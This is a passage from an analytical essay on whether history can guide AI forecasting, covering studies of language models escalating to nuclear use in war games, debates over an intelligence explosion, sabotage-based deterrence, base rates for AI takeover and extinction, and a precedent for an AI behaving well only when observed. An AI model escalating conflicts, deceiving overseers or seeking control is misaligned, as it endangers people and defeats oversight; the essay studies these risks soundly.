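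Some of the models' mistakes were familiar from human history. GPT-5.2 repeatedly overestimated its opponents' restraint. It also attributed Claude's habit of going further than announced to poor self-control, although Claude's written reasoning suggested a deliberate strategy. Payne compares this with the misjudgements Jervis found among statesmen. In the games about rising and declining powers, the models regularly argued for acting before an opportunity closed, which resembles the old lesson about preventive war. But the models had read in the scenario that the opportunity might not come again, so their reasoning is weak evidence that the lesson applies to machines.

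Knowing the situation was not enough to predict the outcome. In a scenario about protecting an alliance, a 16-turn game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive when there was a deadline, so a government that had tested it only without one would have badly overestimated its restraint. The deadline may not explain all of the change, because the deadline scenarios also differed in other ways.

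The rules help explain why nobody conceded, since conceding usually meant losing ground. On each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. The game also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and highly tolerant of risk. No people played it, so nobody knows how often they would have conceded under the same rules. With only 21 games, a few different results would noticeably change the win rates.

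Payne suggests two reasons why the taboo on nuclear use had so little effect on the models. They may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, or the human taboo may be weaker than it looks, because no leader since 1945 has faced enough pressure to break it. If the second explanation is right, the lesson about human restraint was never very reliable, and machines haven't made it obsolete.

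### Comparisons with people

Studies that give people and models the same game are a better test of whether the decision-maker matters. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) put 214 people with experience in the armed forces, intelligence, government or academia into 48 teams. The teams advised an American president in a crisis near Taiwan in which a new AI weapon misfires and kills members of China's maritime militia. Three older models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, simulated teams in the same crisis.

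GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the teams of human experts did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. The more capable models were less like the experts, although three models are too few to show a trend. All three were more likely than the human teams to hold fire unless fired upon, so none was simply more aggressive than people, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon choose targets.

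Lamparth and colleagues also asked the models to write out the discussion within each team. The simulated advisers agreed with one another to a degree the researchers call farcical. Describing them all as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what they did. The simulations therefore failed to reproduce arguments between advisers and the influence of a leader's character, both of which would take up much of a history of the Cuban missile crisis.

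Newer models also match people only in part. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six of them, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with groups of students in four exercises, on the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and an American wildfire. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time. In the second round, which the wildfire exercise did not have, agreement was between 16 and 33 per cent. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would have matched about 17 to 33 per cent of the time, and the models did hardly better than that in the second round.

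That doesn't prove that machines think differently from people, because a second group of students might have disagreed with the first just as often. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance, agreement among the six models was 0.41. Adding the students lowered it only to 0.39, so the students differed from the group not much more than a typical model did. The models' written reasons stressed cooperation and stability and contained little adversarial thinking, which is hard to reconcile with Payne's ruthless leaders.

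### Is the escalation in the model or in the game?

Language models have escalated in war games for as long as researchers have tested them. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had five older models each run simulated worlds of eight nations. Every model escalated at the start, and none showed a significant move towards peace by the end. Before language models existed, replacing human players with computer programs in American war games made play more "rational" but also led to more nuclear use, according to earlier work cited by Lamparth and colleagues.

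The largest recent study found more restraint. Jensen and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and varied which country the model was advising. Eight models from American and Chinese companies answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers in all. In a crisis, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers. The models recommended threatening to use nuclear weapons more often, from 8 per cent of the time for ERNIE to 22 per cent for GLM.

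Part of the gap between this result and Payne's arises because Payne counts games rather than decisions, and an average game had about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, which is more than any of the eight models reached, about 47 per cent of games would include at least one use. That is still far below Payne's 95 per cent, so the rest of the gap must come from the models or the set-up. Both studies used GPT-5.2, so for that model the set-up probably matters most.

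Jensen and colleagues also found that the models' advice was inconsistent. When they asked the same question about a crisis five times, a model gave the same answer every time in 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. The models recommended nuclear threats or use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this difference could be sensible, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. The study has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether experts would be more consistent.

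League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the goals of the game cause much of the escalation. They had models play two nuclear powers with an old border dispute. When the players set their own aims, they found ways to avoid war, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear strikes followed. They ran only a handful of games, and their players could invent moves, while those in Payne's game picked from a list, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model to find out.

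The models' training data may also matter. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to accept defeat or stop a war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and they keep their doubts private. If the training data explains the models' behavior, the models have learned from a distorted record of human strategy, and training them on more of the same documents would not correct the distortion.

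Models can also keep applying a historical lesson after its conditions have gone. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. Prussian officers repeated Frederick's oblique order in 1806 for a similar reason, but unlike the models, they had no record of how their campaign would end.

Wide use of one model would also differ from human decision-making in how errors add up. Clausewitz tolerated fixed methods among junior officers because their errors roughly cancel out. If a thousand officers consult the same model, its errors don't cancel because every copy shares them, and asking it the same question repeatedly won't reveal those errors.

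Lessons about how a particular model behaves may not last long. A diplomat could spend years learning how Khrushchev reacted to pressure, but a developer can replace a model within months. Jensen and colleagues warn that their results apply only to the versions they tested, and newer models have already overtaken most of the models in these studies. Thucydides relied on human nature to keep his history useful, but AI models have no equivalent unless researchers find habits that persist from one generation to the next.

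### Normal technology or intelligence explosion?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to stay in charge and AI to spread slowly. They call AI a "normal technology", though they think it could be as important as electricity. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of a method from the products companies build with it, the first use of those products, and the later changes in how everyone works. Language models, for example, are an invention, and an AI code editor is a product. They see a big gap between the two, and argue that tests of a model can't show whether a product is useful.

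Electricity shows why the later stages can take so long. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work. If AI follows a similar path, a ministry or an army would take years to change its rules, training and habits, and the spread of earlier technologies would be a fair guide to AI's.

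Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability (what it can do) from its power (what it is in a position to do). They expect control to remain mainly with people and organisations, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). On this view, AI won't inevitably replace people as decision-makers, because somebody would have to give it that power.

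MacAskill and Moorhouse expect something much faster, which they call an intelligence explosion. They start from growth rates:

1. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year.
2. Companies can run a model of a given ability about ten times more cheaply each year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5 times.
3. The amount of research AI can do therefore grows about 25 times a year.

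If AI did 4 per cent as much research as people this year, it would do as much as people next year and about 25 times as much the year after. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI is likely to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They expect the fastest progress in fields that depend on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and slower progress where experiments take a long time, as in drug development. They accept that the growth of computing power will eventually run into limits such as electricity supply.

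Both sides agree that human institutions change slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor think this will slow the effects of AI, because organisations have to adopt a technology before it can transform anything. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the technology will keep advancing and leave governments too little time to decide. Who is right may vary by activity. A hospital can wait for better evidence before it lets an AI system treat patients, but an army at war loses soldiers while it waits. In Ukraine, drones came to cause most of the casualties within a few years. War may therefore be among the areas where the normal-technology view is weakest, though armies still took time to work out how to combine drones with infantry and artillery.

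Events in 2026 have supported the early steps of the explosion argument more than the later ones. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. In February, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted that each company would have the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of staff within a year or two, nearly all of them AI systems.

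This doesn't settle how fast the rest of the world will change. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI is helping to build better AI and abruptly changing the work of engineers and researchers, but denies that this leads to a sudden takeoff. Narayanan and Kapoor could also argue that AI companies are the easiest place to adopt AI, because they understand it best and can check much of its work by running code. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if that's true, it isn't evidence that the essay is wrong.

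Better evidence would come from outside the AI companies. The normal-technology view would be harder to defend if the time from a new idea to a weapon in use kept shrinking across many armies, or if governments started to act on AI advice without checking it. MacAskill and Moorhouse would have to explain why so much research was having so little effect if models kept improving while ministries and armies worked much as before.

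### What the nuclear comparison is good for

Writers on AI governance often compare AI with nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some cover the 1940s, when governments first tried to control the bomb. Others cover deterrence and arms races, international bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, or safety rules for nuclear power stations.

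AI differs greatly from nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon has few uses, while AI is useful in almost every business, so a ban would cost far more. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can measure, but AI is software that changes quickly and is hard to detect. Private companies lead AI development. AI has had no event like Hiroshima to convince governments that the danger is real, and experts still disagree about the risks.

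Several of the works therefore treat advanced computer chips as the nearest equivalent of uranium, because chips are physical objects and only a few companies can make the best ones. But chips aren't radioactive, so they are easier to hide than uranium. A thief can also copy the file that contains a trained model, and nuclear technology has no real parallel to this.

Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful, because most of these works don't try to copy nuclear policy. Some borrow concepts, including one that combines a theory of nuclear arms races with a theory of patent races. It finds that spending on safety can increase the danger if it encourages competitors to release immature systems sooner. Others use nuclear history as a warning. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body, because it expected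 the plan to lock in American dominance. A treaty that froze one country's lead in AI might fail in the same way. The history also widens the range of ideas that people take seriously, since great powers once discussed giving up control of their most powerful weapon.

This defence works better for bold ideas than for warnings. A bold idea can be worth discussing even if the two technologies have nothing in common, but the Baruch Plan's failure is a relevant warning only if its cause would also be present in AI negotiations. That seems likely, since a country's reluctance to accept permanent inferiority has little to do with the physics of nuclear weapons. Hatz grants that some common ground is necessary. The review is also limited to works that set out to learn from nuclear history, so it can show how people use the comparison but not how often it misleads them.

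AI is developing so fast that the period of nuclear history most relevant to it may change before researchers have finished studying the current one. Hatz finds that earlier works comparing AI with nuclear technology mostly looked at the discovery of fission and the first attempts at control, while later ones turned to treaties, inspections and the regulation of existing technology.

### Deterrence by sabotage

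The best-known attempt to adapt a nuclear idea to AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). It is named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff that Jervis described. In the AI version, each power can sabotage the infrastructure that its rivals' AI projects need. That threat is supposed to deter any country from trying to dominate the others by building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.

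The deterrence inequality is much harder to satisfy for AI projects than in the nuclear example, where a 1 per cent chance of retaliation was almost enough. A country whose AI project fails may lose only some data centres and a few years. If that loss is a tenth of what the country would gain by building superintelligence first, a threat to stop the project deters it only if rivals have more than a 91 per cent chance of succeeding. Rivals with a 95 per cent chance of discovering the project, and then a 95 per cent chance of stopping it, would have only a 90 per cent chance overall, which is slightly too low.

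These numbers are invented. The loss would be larger if the country feared that sabotage could lead to war, and if the loss equalled the gain, a 50 per cent chance would be enough. But the same fear would also discourage the saboteur.

Critics of the proposal include Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, analysts at RAND. Rivals may not notice a dangerous project in time, because better software could bring a breakthrough without any new construction. Deciding when to act is also difficult, because an AI project, unlike a missile launch, has no obvious moment at which it becomes intolerable. In addition, the leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Israel could bomb reactors in Iraq and Syria because neither could reply with a nuclear strike. The lesson about preventive war therefore suggests that open attacks on American or Chinese data centres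 are unlikely, even if one country expects the other to overtake it.

Covert sabotage is more plausible. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant around 2010 without starting a war, though Iran went on enriching uranium. A supporter of the proposal could say that repeated delays would be useful even if they never deterred anyone. Large data centres are also hard to hide, and according to one work in Hatz's review, checking on AI could become manageable if inspectors concentrated on chips.

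Sabotage as a deterrent also depends on rivals backing down when threatened. In Payne's games, opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes, though the rules penalised backing down. A government that relied on AI advice in a dispute over data centres would need to test how the model responds to threats, and retest it after every update.

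## Would a world transformed by AI fall outside every historical reference class?

Besides nuclear weapons, writers have compared AI with the steam engine, the Spanish conquest of Peru and the arrival of humans among the mammoths. These comparisons put AI in different reference classes, which support very different forecasts. History can help predict whether rival governments will race to build AI systems, though some people think AI is too new for any class to fit. They are right about some other questions, such as how AI systems would bargain with one another.

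### What the claim has to mean

A world transformed by AI would not literally fall outside every historical reference class, because any event belongs to a huge number of them. The arrival of advanced AI would count as a new technology, a product launch and a shift in the balance of power. Each of those classes has plenty of past members, but the problem is that the classes have different base rates.

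Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In a standard example, a rodeo has 1,000 spectators, only ten of whom paid. Ten of the spectators are former Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is a Canadian former scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99 per cent if we class him as a spectator, 33 per cent as a Canadian and 10 per cent as a scout. Using the narrowest class doesn't help, because Alfred is the only Canadian former scout there and we have no others to compare him with.

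The philosopher Alan Hájek argues that every major account of probability has some version of the reference class problem, not only those that define a probability as a frequency within a class. In his view a probability is always conditional on something, so "the chance that Alfred paid" is incomplete until we say what we are taking as given.

An insurer can cope with the reference class problem better than an AI forecaster can. If it puts its customers in the wrong classes, thousands of them will die earlier or later than it predicted, and it can use those deaths to correct the classes. Advanced AI will arrive only once, so the forecaster may learn which class was right too late for the answer to be of much use.

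The serious version of the claim is that, for a particular question, no class of past cases gives a reliable base rate, and more cases of the same kinds wouldn't help. For this to be true, the link between circumstances and outcomes must have changed, so that even a perfect record of the past would mislead. Anyone who makes the claim should therefore be able to say which question they mean and what has changed.

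### The classes people propose

| Class | Typical cases | What it suggests about AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Printing, steam, electricity | Large effects spread over decades, with people in charge | None of these could make plans of its own |
| Shifts in economic growth | Farming, industry | A sudden rise in the pace of change | There are only two cases |
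| More capable newcomers | Humans among other animals, Spaniards in Peru | The weaker side loses control | The weaker side didn't design the newcomers |
| Large organisations | Companies, governments | Power moves to bodies that can do more than any one person | They consist of people |

The first class supports the view of AI as a normal technology. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, for instance, thinks AI has more in common with electricity or the combustion engine than with a weapon. The third class supports much gloomier forecasts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that our fate could come to depend on machines in the same way.

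Iskander Rehman suggests in *Making sense of the AI revolution* (Engelsberg Ideas) that the closest parallel to AI far beyond human ability may be the discovery of an advanced alien civilisation. A 1961 report for NASA suggested that such a discovery might shake scientists and engineers the most. But nobody has discovered an alien civilisation, so this reference class contains no historical cases.

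Rehman also points out that nuclear history has no equivalent of the alignment problem, the difficulty of keeping an AI's aims compatible with those of the people it is supposed to serve. He recommends combining several analogies and using them to find new questions rather than to "dictate clear probabilities". This is good advice for deciding what to worry about, but a government choosing between two policies needs at least a rough idea of how likely the outcomes are.

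### Turning the classes into numbers

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected dozens of base rates that might apply to AI far more capable than people. They give starting estimates, or priors, of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070, and of 5 to 60 per cent for the share of humanity's current resources that AI would control. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and expects readers to adjust the figures in light of other arguments.

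Much of the spread in the extinction estimates comes from the choice of class. These are the figures for the first 50 years:

| Class | What counts as the outcome | Weighted average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Another species dies out | 6.7% | 0 to 67% |
| Threatening inventions | Humans die out | 3.9% | 0.6 to 6.3% |
| Consumer products | A serious defect | 2.3% | Almost 0 to 58.5% |
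| AI systems so far | An incident kills 8 billion people | 0.07% | 0 to 0.1% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and engineered diseases | Humans die out | 0.005% | 0 to 0.056% |

The average for newly capable species is more than a thousand times the average for known threats. The outcomes also differ, since a faulty car part is far less serious than the end of humanity.

A single class can also give very different answers. About half of all species of megafauna, the largest land animals, died out after humans reached them. If AI is to humans as humans were to those animals, the prior is 50 per cent. But other intelligent species have not caused extinctions, as far as Freitas-Groff knows. Dividing the 50 per cent among the eight species of great ape gives 6.25 per cent, and among some 450 species of primate, 0.11 per cent. Counting genera (groups of related species) instead raises the share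 lost to 67 per cent, which gives 16.8 per cent when divided among the four genera of great apes.

The class of threatening inventions presents a different difficulty because no invention has caused human extinction. The estimated risk therefore depends entirely on how many inventions the forecaster counts and what they assume beforehand. Freitas-Groff in effect adds half an imaginary extinction and half an imaginary survival to the record, so after n inventions without an extinction, the estimate is 0.5/(n + 1). With the same history, grouping the inventions that might once have looked threatening into about nine categories gives 5 per cent, while counting about 81 of them individually gives 0.6 per cent. The record would also show no extinctions however dangerous inventions had been, because nobody would have survived to record one.

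Two more choices widen the range. The first is how fast AI would act. Humans took thousands of years to wipe out the megafauna, so if AI moved at the same speed, the chance of extinction in its first ten years would be close to zero. If its speed depended on how much computing it did, about a quarter of the effect could come in those ten years. Freitas-Groff weights the two assumptions equally.

The second choice is how to average. Suppose one class gives 10 per cent and another gives 0.001 per cent. Their ordinary average is 5 per cent, but their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.1 per cent. Across all the classes of extinction risk, the ordinary average over 50 years is 3.75 per cent and the geometric mean is 0.03 per cent. Nothing in the historical record shows which average is better.

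The estimates for control are closer together, but they mix very different quantities, including the share of land that humans use, the share of the world's assets that companies hold, and the chance that a major invention transforms society. Companies hold more than half of the world's assets by one measure, but people own the companies and work in them. A figure of 60 per cent could therefore apply to anything from a takeover by machines to an economy in which software runs most businesses.

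Sceptics call such arguments "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering with a class that favours its own view. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that it is useful to see which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or a low estimate. Here, how much someone worries about extinction should depend largely on how seriously they take the comparison with humans and other animals. Freitas-Groff also concludes that the risk is too high to dismiss as a remote possibility, although most of the classes don't support a chance above one half.

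This is a fair defence, but it shows that the classes aren't enough on their own. Whether to divide by one, eight or 450 depends on what made humans so destructive. If it was general intelligence, which other apes have to some degree, dividing makes sense. If it was something only humans reached, such as the ability to build on earlier generations' discoveries, the other apes don't belong in the class. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has pointed out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. So a forecaster needs a theory about intelligence and power to choose the class, and much of the disagreement about AI is over that theory. The serious version of the claim therefore holds up well for extinction.

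### Popper and the growth of knowledge

A more general case for exempting AI from historical comparison starts from the fact that nobody can know what later generations will discover. The philosopher Karl Popper used this fact in 1957 against Marxists and others who thought they had found laws of history. *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out his argument:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
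2. Nobody can predict, by scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. A scientific theory of historical development can't serve as a basis for prediction, so the search for one is a mistake.

Popper's reason for the second step was that a discovery we could foresee in full would already be part of what we know. Someone in 1957 who understood exactly how the internet would work would already have invented it. Popper also said he could prove that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a "calculating machine", can predict its own future results.

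The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains another of his arguments. Popper held that long-range prophecy works only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent". The solar system is all three, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. Their success had encouraged the hope that social scientists could predict revolutions the same way, but human society has none of these properties. Popper also warned against confusing a trend with a law. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produced it, so a long record of technical progress doesn't show that progress must continue.

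Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second step is true only by definition, because Popper defines future knowledge as what people don't know yet. Similarly, a professor could tell a class that they can't know the answers they don't know, which is true but doesn't show that there are any questions they can't answer. The article also argues that even if many developments are unpredictable, others may not be. For example, some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build one.

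The objection weakens Popper's claim to have a logical proof, but his conclusion doesn't need one. Discoveries have regularly surprised people, and the article accepts that they probably will continue to. The bigger problem with using Popper to exempt AI from historical lessons is that his argument applies to every period in which knowledge grows. It was just as true in 1850, yet some lessons from before 1850 still hold.

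But AI could make the problem worse. If it produced a century of discoveries in ten years, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, a ten-year forecast would be about as exposed to surprises as a forecast made in 1925 for 2025. That would shorten the useful range of many forecasts without ruling out all of them.

Popper made an exception for predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, and thought economists could use them to test their theories. He rejected prophecies such as "There will be a war in 2035", but his argument doesn't apply to a conditional prediction such as "A state that expects a rival to overtake it is more likely to attack, if war would do it little harm." New knowledge can make a conditional prediction useless by removing its conditions, or false by changing how the actors choose, but somebody would have to show that it had done either.

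### Is the exemption self-sealing?

*But AI is Different* argues that people who worry about AI use its novelty to dismiss any evidence against their view. The essay gives three examples. When someone points out that rulers have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, they reply that those populations had ordinary human goals and limited power. When someone objects that humans and chimpanzees don't relentlessly pursue a single aim, they reply that a more intelligent system might. And when someone notes that AI progress depends on the slow work of building data centres, they reply that a clever enough system would find a way round that constraint.

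The essay calls this "self-sealing" because of three moves: placing superintelligence outside any sample of past cases, assuming that enough intelligence overcomes any obstacle, and describing the future system so loosely that it can differ from a precedent in whatever way the argument requires. If no observation can count against the premise, people who agree on all the facts can still put the risk at 1 per cent or at 50 per cent.

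This describes some arguments for AI being different well, but not all of them. A person can avoid the charge by naming the difference and saying what they would expect to see if it weren't there. For example, someone who thinks history misleads because AI systems choose differently from people can give both the same crisis and compare their decisions, as Lamparth and colleagues did. If the decisions had all matched, the case for an exemption would have been weaker.

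The essay's own example of self-improvement shows that facts can bear on the premise. The essay says that current systems show no sign of improving themselves and that no company fires its programmers to buy computing power. But AI's growing share of the work at AI companies is evidence for an intelligence explosion, though not proof of one, just as it would have been evidence against one if AI had turned out to be useless for AI research.

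The essay also claims that philosophical arguments have a poor record as forecasts. It quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the Russian revolutionaries, who argued endlessly about the working class and the laws of development. In Patel's view, none of them anticipated what now seems far more relevant to economic growth, such as voluntary exchange and knowledge spread across many people. The essay adds that scholars still disagree about what ended slavery, despite having full archives, so predictions about an unprecedented system should be even less reliable.

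However, one group of revolutionaries is too few to establish a track record. Brodie's main predictions about nuclear deterrence did rather well, although he had no cases to go on. A proper test, which the essay doesn't attempt, would list many such arguments, including forgotten ones, and count how many came true.

In the comments, an AI agent posting as Luci replied that the point about slavery also applies to sceptics. If people can't be confident that AI falls outside a reference class, they can't be confident that it belongs in one either, so both sides should be more uncertain. Luci added that uncertainty about a possible disaster is normally a reason for caution. Luci seems right about the uncertainty, but how much caution is sensible also depends on the downsides of the precautions.

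Another commenter separated questions by whether there is a known mechanism. Past technologies are a good guide to how quickly businesses will adopt AI, but a poor guide to whether AI could take over all mental work. It is easy to see how AI might do that, but electricity and television had no means to, so the fact that they didn't is hardly evidence about AI.

### What can a list of precedents prove?

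The economist James Miller rejects the exemption for a different reason. He thinks AI is dangerous because it resembles things that have already happened. He describes thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong and gives historical or natural precedents for each. Cortés and Pizarro overthrew empires with small forces by finding allies and exploiting internal divisions. Cancer cells redirect the body's blood supply and hide from its immune system. Harvard, which Puritans founded to train ministers, gradually became an institution they would hardly recognise.

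Miller's list counts against the claim that worries about AI always depend on treating it as different. But he chose the precedents after deciding what they should illustrate, and he had all of history, plus biology and business, to choose from. If one episode in a hundred resembles a given danger by coincidence, someone who searches 500 episodes has a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one match. The search would succeed whether or not AI posed that danger, so finding a match is almost no evidence either way.

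One could just as easily compile the opposite list. In 1528 the Spanish commander Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, of whom only four survived. Many people also feared technologies that turned out to be manageable. Clausewitz distrusted long lists of battles because it is no harder to list battles that point the other way.

Some of the precedents support both sides. Miller cites Greyball, a program Uber used between 2014 and 2017 to identify officials who were trying to investigate the company and show them cars that weren't there. He treats this as a model of how an AI might behave well only when observed. But reporters exposed Greyball, so it is also a precedent for catching a deceiver.

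Precedents chosen after the outcome is known can still prove that something is possible. Pizarro's conquest shows that a few hundred people can bring down a state with millions of subjects. To estimate how often this happens, a historian would have to define the class of cases and what counts as success before looking at the results. The class might be every Spanish expedition of fewer than 1,000 men to the American mainland before 1600. The historian would then count the failures as well as the successes.

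Even a careful count would not show why Spanish expeditions succeeded. Disease and civil war had weakened the Inca Empire before Pizarro captured its ruler. If those were the main reasons for his success, the expeditions' success rate would be better evidence of how vulnerable divided and sick societies are than of what clever newcomers can do. It would be most relevant to an AI that appeared during a crisis.

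### Past breaks as a class of their own

If advanced AI would be a break from the past, it can be compared with earlier breaks instead of with ordinary technologies. The economist Robin Hanson did this for economic growth in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998). He found that estimates of world output over two million years fit a sequence of three growth modes, which he called hunting, farming and industry. Each mode grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. He wrote that this "weakly suggests" that a new mode, in which the economy would double in days, could appear within the next century.

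This depends on the next transition being similar to the earlier ones in how much it changes the growth rate and related quantities, a condition that *A note on historical economic growth* quotes from the paper. There are only two transitions between the three modes, and they were not alike. In Hanson's model, farming replaced hunting, while industry worked alongside farming, which made the industrial revolution a smoother change.

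Hanson's estimates show how much a forecast based on two cases can vary. An earlier summary, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, put the next doubling time at between one month and four years. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson says the economy now doubles about every 15 years, about 60 times faster than under farming. But he thinks the change to industry is still under way and that the doubling time will fall to about six years, which would be 150 times faster than under farming. Another 60-fold jump from today's rate would bring the doubling time to three months, while a 150-fold jump from the six-year rate would bring it to about 15 days.

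A reference class of two jumps in growth is a weak guide to the size of the next one. Suppose the next jump comes from the same process as the last two. Whatever that process is, the new jump is equally likely to be the smallest, the middle or the largest of the three, so there is only a one-in-three chance that it will fall between the other two. For a 90 per cent chance that the next jump would fall within the range of past ones, we would need 19 past jumps. This also assumes that there will be another jump, which two cases can't establish.

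The data are also poor. Hanson adapted a series in which the economist Brad DeLong had joined modern output figures to much older population estimates. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* who had modelled long-run growth wrote that the data are so bad that "fancy math" may add little to verbal debate. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the long-term trend, but Open Philanthropy argues in a report on explosive growth that 120 years of steady growth aren't enough to rule out another rise in the growth rate. The growth modes are good evidence that the pace of change isn't fixed, but weak evidence about when it will next change or by how much.

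The class of breaks could extend beyond economics to include the French Revolution, printing and the atomic bomb, which would give more cases but make them less alike. It would also have a selection problem, because people remember an apparent break only if it turned out to be real. A forecaster needs to know how often things that look like breaks beforehand turn out to be breaks. For inventions, Freitas-Groff estimates the chance of transforming the world over 50 years at about 18 per cent if the class contains only those that might have looked transformative in advance, and about 1 per cent if it contains all historic inventions.

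Past breaks are more useful for showing which kinds of lesson tend to survive. Suppose someone lists five great breaks and finds that rivalry between powerful groups continued through all of them. Adding half an imaginary case in which it continued and half in which it ended, as Freitas-Groff does, gives a chance of 5.5/6, or 92 per cent, that it will continue through a sixth. But the rivals were human in every case, so the estimate is reasonable if people still lead the rival groups and has little value if AI systems lead them.

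### How far history informs particular questions

History is a good guide to whether rivals will race to build advanced AI. Races happen when each side fears falling behind and can't be sure the other will hold back, whatever they are competing over, and there are many past cases. The nuclear arms race, for example, went on even when Jervis's theory implied it should fade. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme. There are exceptions, such as Britain's decision to let the United States overtake it without a war, and we can't tell from past races how fast an AI race would go. But as long as people run the governments and companies involved, a forecaster should expect them to race unless something unusual stops them.

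History is also fairly informative about whether secrets will leak. Spies inside the American atomic project helped the Soviet Union test a bomb only four years after Hiroshima. But the Byzantine Empire kept the recipe for Greek fire, a liquid that burned enemy ships, secret for centuries. The record makes leaks look more common than they are, because a secret that nobody gave away may not appear in it. For AI, the way secrets escape matters more than the overall rate. Most of the famous leaks came from spies, people who had doubts about their work, or people who had fallen out with their employers. These cases remain relevant while thousands of people work on AI. If AI systems did nearly all of the work, fewer people could leak secrets, though theft would still be possible.

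It is much harder to say whether one actor could dominate all the others, because different reference classes give different answers. Small groups with an advantage have conquered whole regions, but nobody has ruled the world. Napoleon's success united most of Europe against him. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it didn't use that lead to take control of the Soviet Union. These cases suggest that leads usually run out before the leader can turn them into lasting control.

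That pattern may depend on slow growth. If one country is six months ahead of an otherwise equal rival and both economies double every 15 years, the leader's economy is only 2 per cent larger. If both double every month, the lower end of Hanson's first estimate, the same lead makes it 64 times larger. This calculation assumes that the leader can keep its methods secret and that the rival doesn't interfere, and both assumptions are doubtful. Even so, a long record of failed attempts at domination isn't enough to show that future attempts would fail. That conclusion also requires an argument that growth will stay slow, or that rivals will catch up faster when it speeds up.

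History is least useful for predicting whether AI systems will bargain as states do, because every treaty, surrender and broken promise on record involved people on both sides. Fearon's two obstacles to a deal, private information and commitment problems, are still worth looking for. AI systems might overcome both more easily than governments do, for example if they could let each other inspect how they make decisions. But they might also care less about avoiding a war. More diplomatic history wouldn't show which is more likely.

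Researchers can gather new evidence on this question more easily than on the other three, because they can make AI systems bargain thousands of times. Payne's war games are an early example. But a rate measured in such experiments would be reliable only for systems, rules and stakes close to those the researchers tested.

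## Does a lack of precedent weaken AI strategists or favour them?

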